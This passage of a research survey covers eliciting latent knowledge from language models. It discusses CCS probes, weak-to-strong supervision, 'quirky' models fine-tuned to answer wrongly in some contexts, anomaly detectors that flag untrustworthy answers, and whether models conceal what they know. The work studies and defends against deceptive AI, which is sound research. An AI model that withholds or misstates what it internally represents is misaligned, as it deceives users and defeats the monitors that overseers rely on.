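The number of candidates has little effect on how many checks are needed. If there are K false labellings and each differs from the truth on at least 20% of the questions, the probability that any of them passes n checks is at most K × 0.8ⁿ. Keeping this below 5% takes 45 checks for the 1,024 candidates that Burns was willing to allow, and 76 for the roughly one million combinations of Roger's 20 directions.

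These calculations assume that people can check any question. If they can check only the 800 questions that the supervisor gets right, the two labellings agree on every checked question, so no number of checks can separate them. Comparing the labellings would identify the 200 disputed questions without any labels, but those are the ones people can't answer. If people tried to answer them and made the supervisor's mistake of forgetting to carry, their checks would favour the supervisor's labels. Settling just one disputed question with a calculator would be enough to separate the labellings.

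The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training. The evaluator need not be a person, so the theorem also applies to a weak model that supervises a stronger one.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for numerical predictions. It describes two possible worlds with the same inputs, the same two supervisors and the same student, but each correct answer in one world is the negative of the corresponding answer in the other. In the first world, a student trained on supervisor 1's labels does worse than that supervisor, with a mean squared error of 4.25 compared with the supervisor's 3.25. In the second world, the student does better, with an error of 8.25 compared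 with 11.25.

Any procedure that uses only unlabelled data to decide whether training on supervisor 1 would help is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. In this example, one exact correct label would be enough to decide, because its sign identifies the world. More generally, Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Their theory assumes that the student's predictions depend linearly on the labels, so it does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

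Labels for easier questions could substitute for labels on the hard ones, but only if what the probe learns from them generalizes to the hard questions. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe using the CCS loss on unlabelled hard questions and a supervised loss on labelled comparisons of numbers. On the political statements, this probe still followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. They warn that without correct answers for the actual task, such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

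Training on correct labels can even make a model's answers worse on a different kind of text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correct judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The model then distinguished human-written newspaper articles from AI-written ones by a different generator with an AUROC of about 0.94. On short chat messages, its AUROC was about 0.34, which is worse than guessing, because the features that identified generated news didn't distinguish generated chats in the same way.

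### Right answers in models trained to give wrong ones

Although consistency can't rule out imitation, a probe may still find the right answer in practice. Mallen and Belrose tested this by fine-tuning eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 data sets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The training labels are correct when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follow a plausible mistake when it contains "Bob". For example, Bob's labels may depend on whether words like "not" appear when the task is to spot contradictory sentences, or on whether a review contains positive words when the task is to judge its sentiment.

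In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This simulates a situation where people can verify only easy answers and then receive wrong answers to hard questions.

Mallen and Belrose measured the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered. The bottom of the gap was an AUROC of 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. The top was 0.87, from probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The averages over models and data sets were:

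| Method | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | all questions, without labels | 15% |
| Top principal component | all questions, without labels | 36% |

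The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, and CCS reached about 0.71 when it learned from Alice's easy questions. Probes trained on Alice's questions could have learned to predict either which answer is right or which answer the model will give, since both fit the training data. In the middle layers, their predictions mostly matched the right answer even in Bob's contexts, while in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output.

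Mallen and Belrose chose the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on Alice's questions as it did at any layer. This rule doesn't use Bob's questions, so someone who could check only Alice's answers could also apply it.

CCS and PCA rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their performance in Alice's contexts predicted their performance in Bob's well. Supervised probes were less predictable but more accurate overall. Predictability is valuable when people can test a probe only on easy questions, but it doesn't make up for inaccuracy even on those questions.

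The drop from 54% to 15% is more troubling for CCS, because an unsupervised method is supposed to benefit from learning on the hard questions directly. Mallen and Belrose conclude that the main advantage of CCS and PCA is an inductive bias towards answers that don't depend on the context, rather than the absence of labels. The drop may have occurred because the full data contain both names, which could combine with the answer word as "Banana" and "Shed" did, but Mallen and Belrose didn't test this.

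CCS also depended heavily on the wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with one template but fell slightly below the bottom of the gap (−1%) with a mixture of at least ten. The figure rose to 52% when every text in the mixture ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct.

The quirky models are more favourable to probes than the arithmetic example, because fine-tuning had taught them the right answers to hard questions in Alice's contexts, whereas the arithmetic student was given only the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI raise a similar concern about their own experiments. Today's models may have been trained on text that demonstrates the relevant abilities, while future models may have superhuman abilities that never appear in any text. Those abilities would probably be harder to elicit.

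### Flagging suspicious answers

Probes can also detect when an answer may be untrustworthy, without determining the right answer. Mallen and Belrose did this with anomaly detection. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the outputs of probes from every layer on Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far the outputs for each new question lay from the distribution's mean, accounting for how the outputs normally vary together. This method requires trusted examples, but no examples of untruthful behaviour.

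The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95 using supervised probes and 0.90 using CCS probes. So probes that recovered only about half the gap in answers could still show that the model was computing its answers differently.

A later experiment makes the result look less impressive. In the original data, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by detecting the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each kind of behaviour and tested the detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted examples. On Mistral 7B, detection became harder on most of the data sets, often much harder.

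No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Among those that also learned from the unlabelled test questions, the best averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.81 on questions where the normal and abnormal rules give the same answer and 0.77 on questions where they give different ones. It was therefore partly detecting an unusual context, not just wrong answers.

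### When a probe and an answer disagree

The quirky models gave wrong answers because researchers trained them to. Laubrock found a similar gap in ordinary base models, which had only learned to predict text. The study compared linear probes with the models' own answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The table gives approximate AUROCs, converted from the study's measure of sensitivity:

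| Model | Probe on the base model | Answers of the base model | Answers after all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on labelled examples could separate true from false statements perfectly, but the models made little use of this information in their answers. Apertus tended to give "True" a higher probability for false statements than for true ones. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations fixed both models' answers, and the probes still separated the statements perfectly.

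The study also shows how a different consistency test could expose a bad probe. In both base models, probes trained only on plain statements usually scored false negated statements higher than true ones, with AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.16. Laubrock interprets this to mean that the probes detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". Such a probe would rate both "Bokaro is in India" and "Bokaro is not in India" as true. Polarity-aware CCS could reveal this contradiction without labels.

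*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) argues against concluding that a model "knows" the right answer and withholds it whenever a probe does better than the model's output. The paper compares the probability that a probe gives to the right answer with the probability that the model gives it when asked. If models were concealing the truth, the probe should often be confidently right when the model is confidently wrong.

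Such cases were uncommon. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain, and the pattern was roughly symmetrical. The difference in overall accuracy can hide disagreements in both directions. For example, if a probe is right on 75% of 1,000 questions and the model on 70%, the probe might be right on 150 questions that the model gets wrong, while the model is right on 100 that the probe gets wrong.

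According to a talk on the paper, the probe's advantage seems to come mostly from calibration. A calibrated probe is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. The probe had learned from many examples of the task, while the model had seen none. When the researchers also fine-tuned the model on examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's. They got the same result in unpublished experiments that used a contrast-consistency objective instead of a supervised one.

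*Cognitive Dissonance* treats the probe and the output as two prediction pathways. A weighted combination, with weights chosen to suit the data, did better than either alone. A probe can therefore add useful information even when the model isn't hiding anything.

However, calibration can't explain all of Laubrock's results. Changing the threshold between "True" and "False" affects how often a model gives each answer, but not which statements it ranks as more likely to be true, so it can't turn an AUROC of 0.27 into 1.00. Apertus must have combined the available information wrongly or used other information. That isn't evidence of concealment, because the base model also answered "False" to almost every negated statement, and ordinary fine-tuning corrected this.

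*Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, suggests that a probe can be more accurate than a model's output for different reasons, even within one model family. On one image-comparison task, recalibrating the output closed this gap completely for Qwen3-VL-2B, but for Qwen3-VL-8B the probe remained about 20 percentage points more accurate. Changing the activations along the directions that the probe used indicated that the model's answer didn't depend on those directions. A probe can therefore find correct information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

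### How much hope to place in consistency

Farquhar and colleagues originally hoped to detect deception by comparing what a model says with the knowledge that CCS recovers from it. They estimated a probability of over 95% that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and 70% for unsupervised consistency methods in general, based on a 2023 poll of five of the paper's six authors.

The two figures differ because of what they had tested, since the case against future methods rests largely on the argument about simulated agents. They think a complete solution to ELK is somewhere between extremely difficult and practically impossible, but mostly agree that partial solutions are "hard but possible". They think using labels is probably feasible in many less extreme cases and would be a good place to start.

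The results from quirky models fit this view fairly well. Supervised probes did better than CCS, and CCS worked best when its training questions came from contexts that people could trust.

Farquhar and colleagues would be considerably more optimistic if someone proposed an objective way to tell whether a model's own knowledge is among the features a search has found. They don't think the CCS experiments provide one, because a simulated person's beliefs could match the human labels on most of the same questions. A convincing demonstration would need questions where the model's knowledge differs from those beliefs, and an independent way to establish what the model knows.
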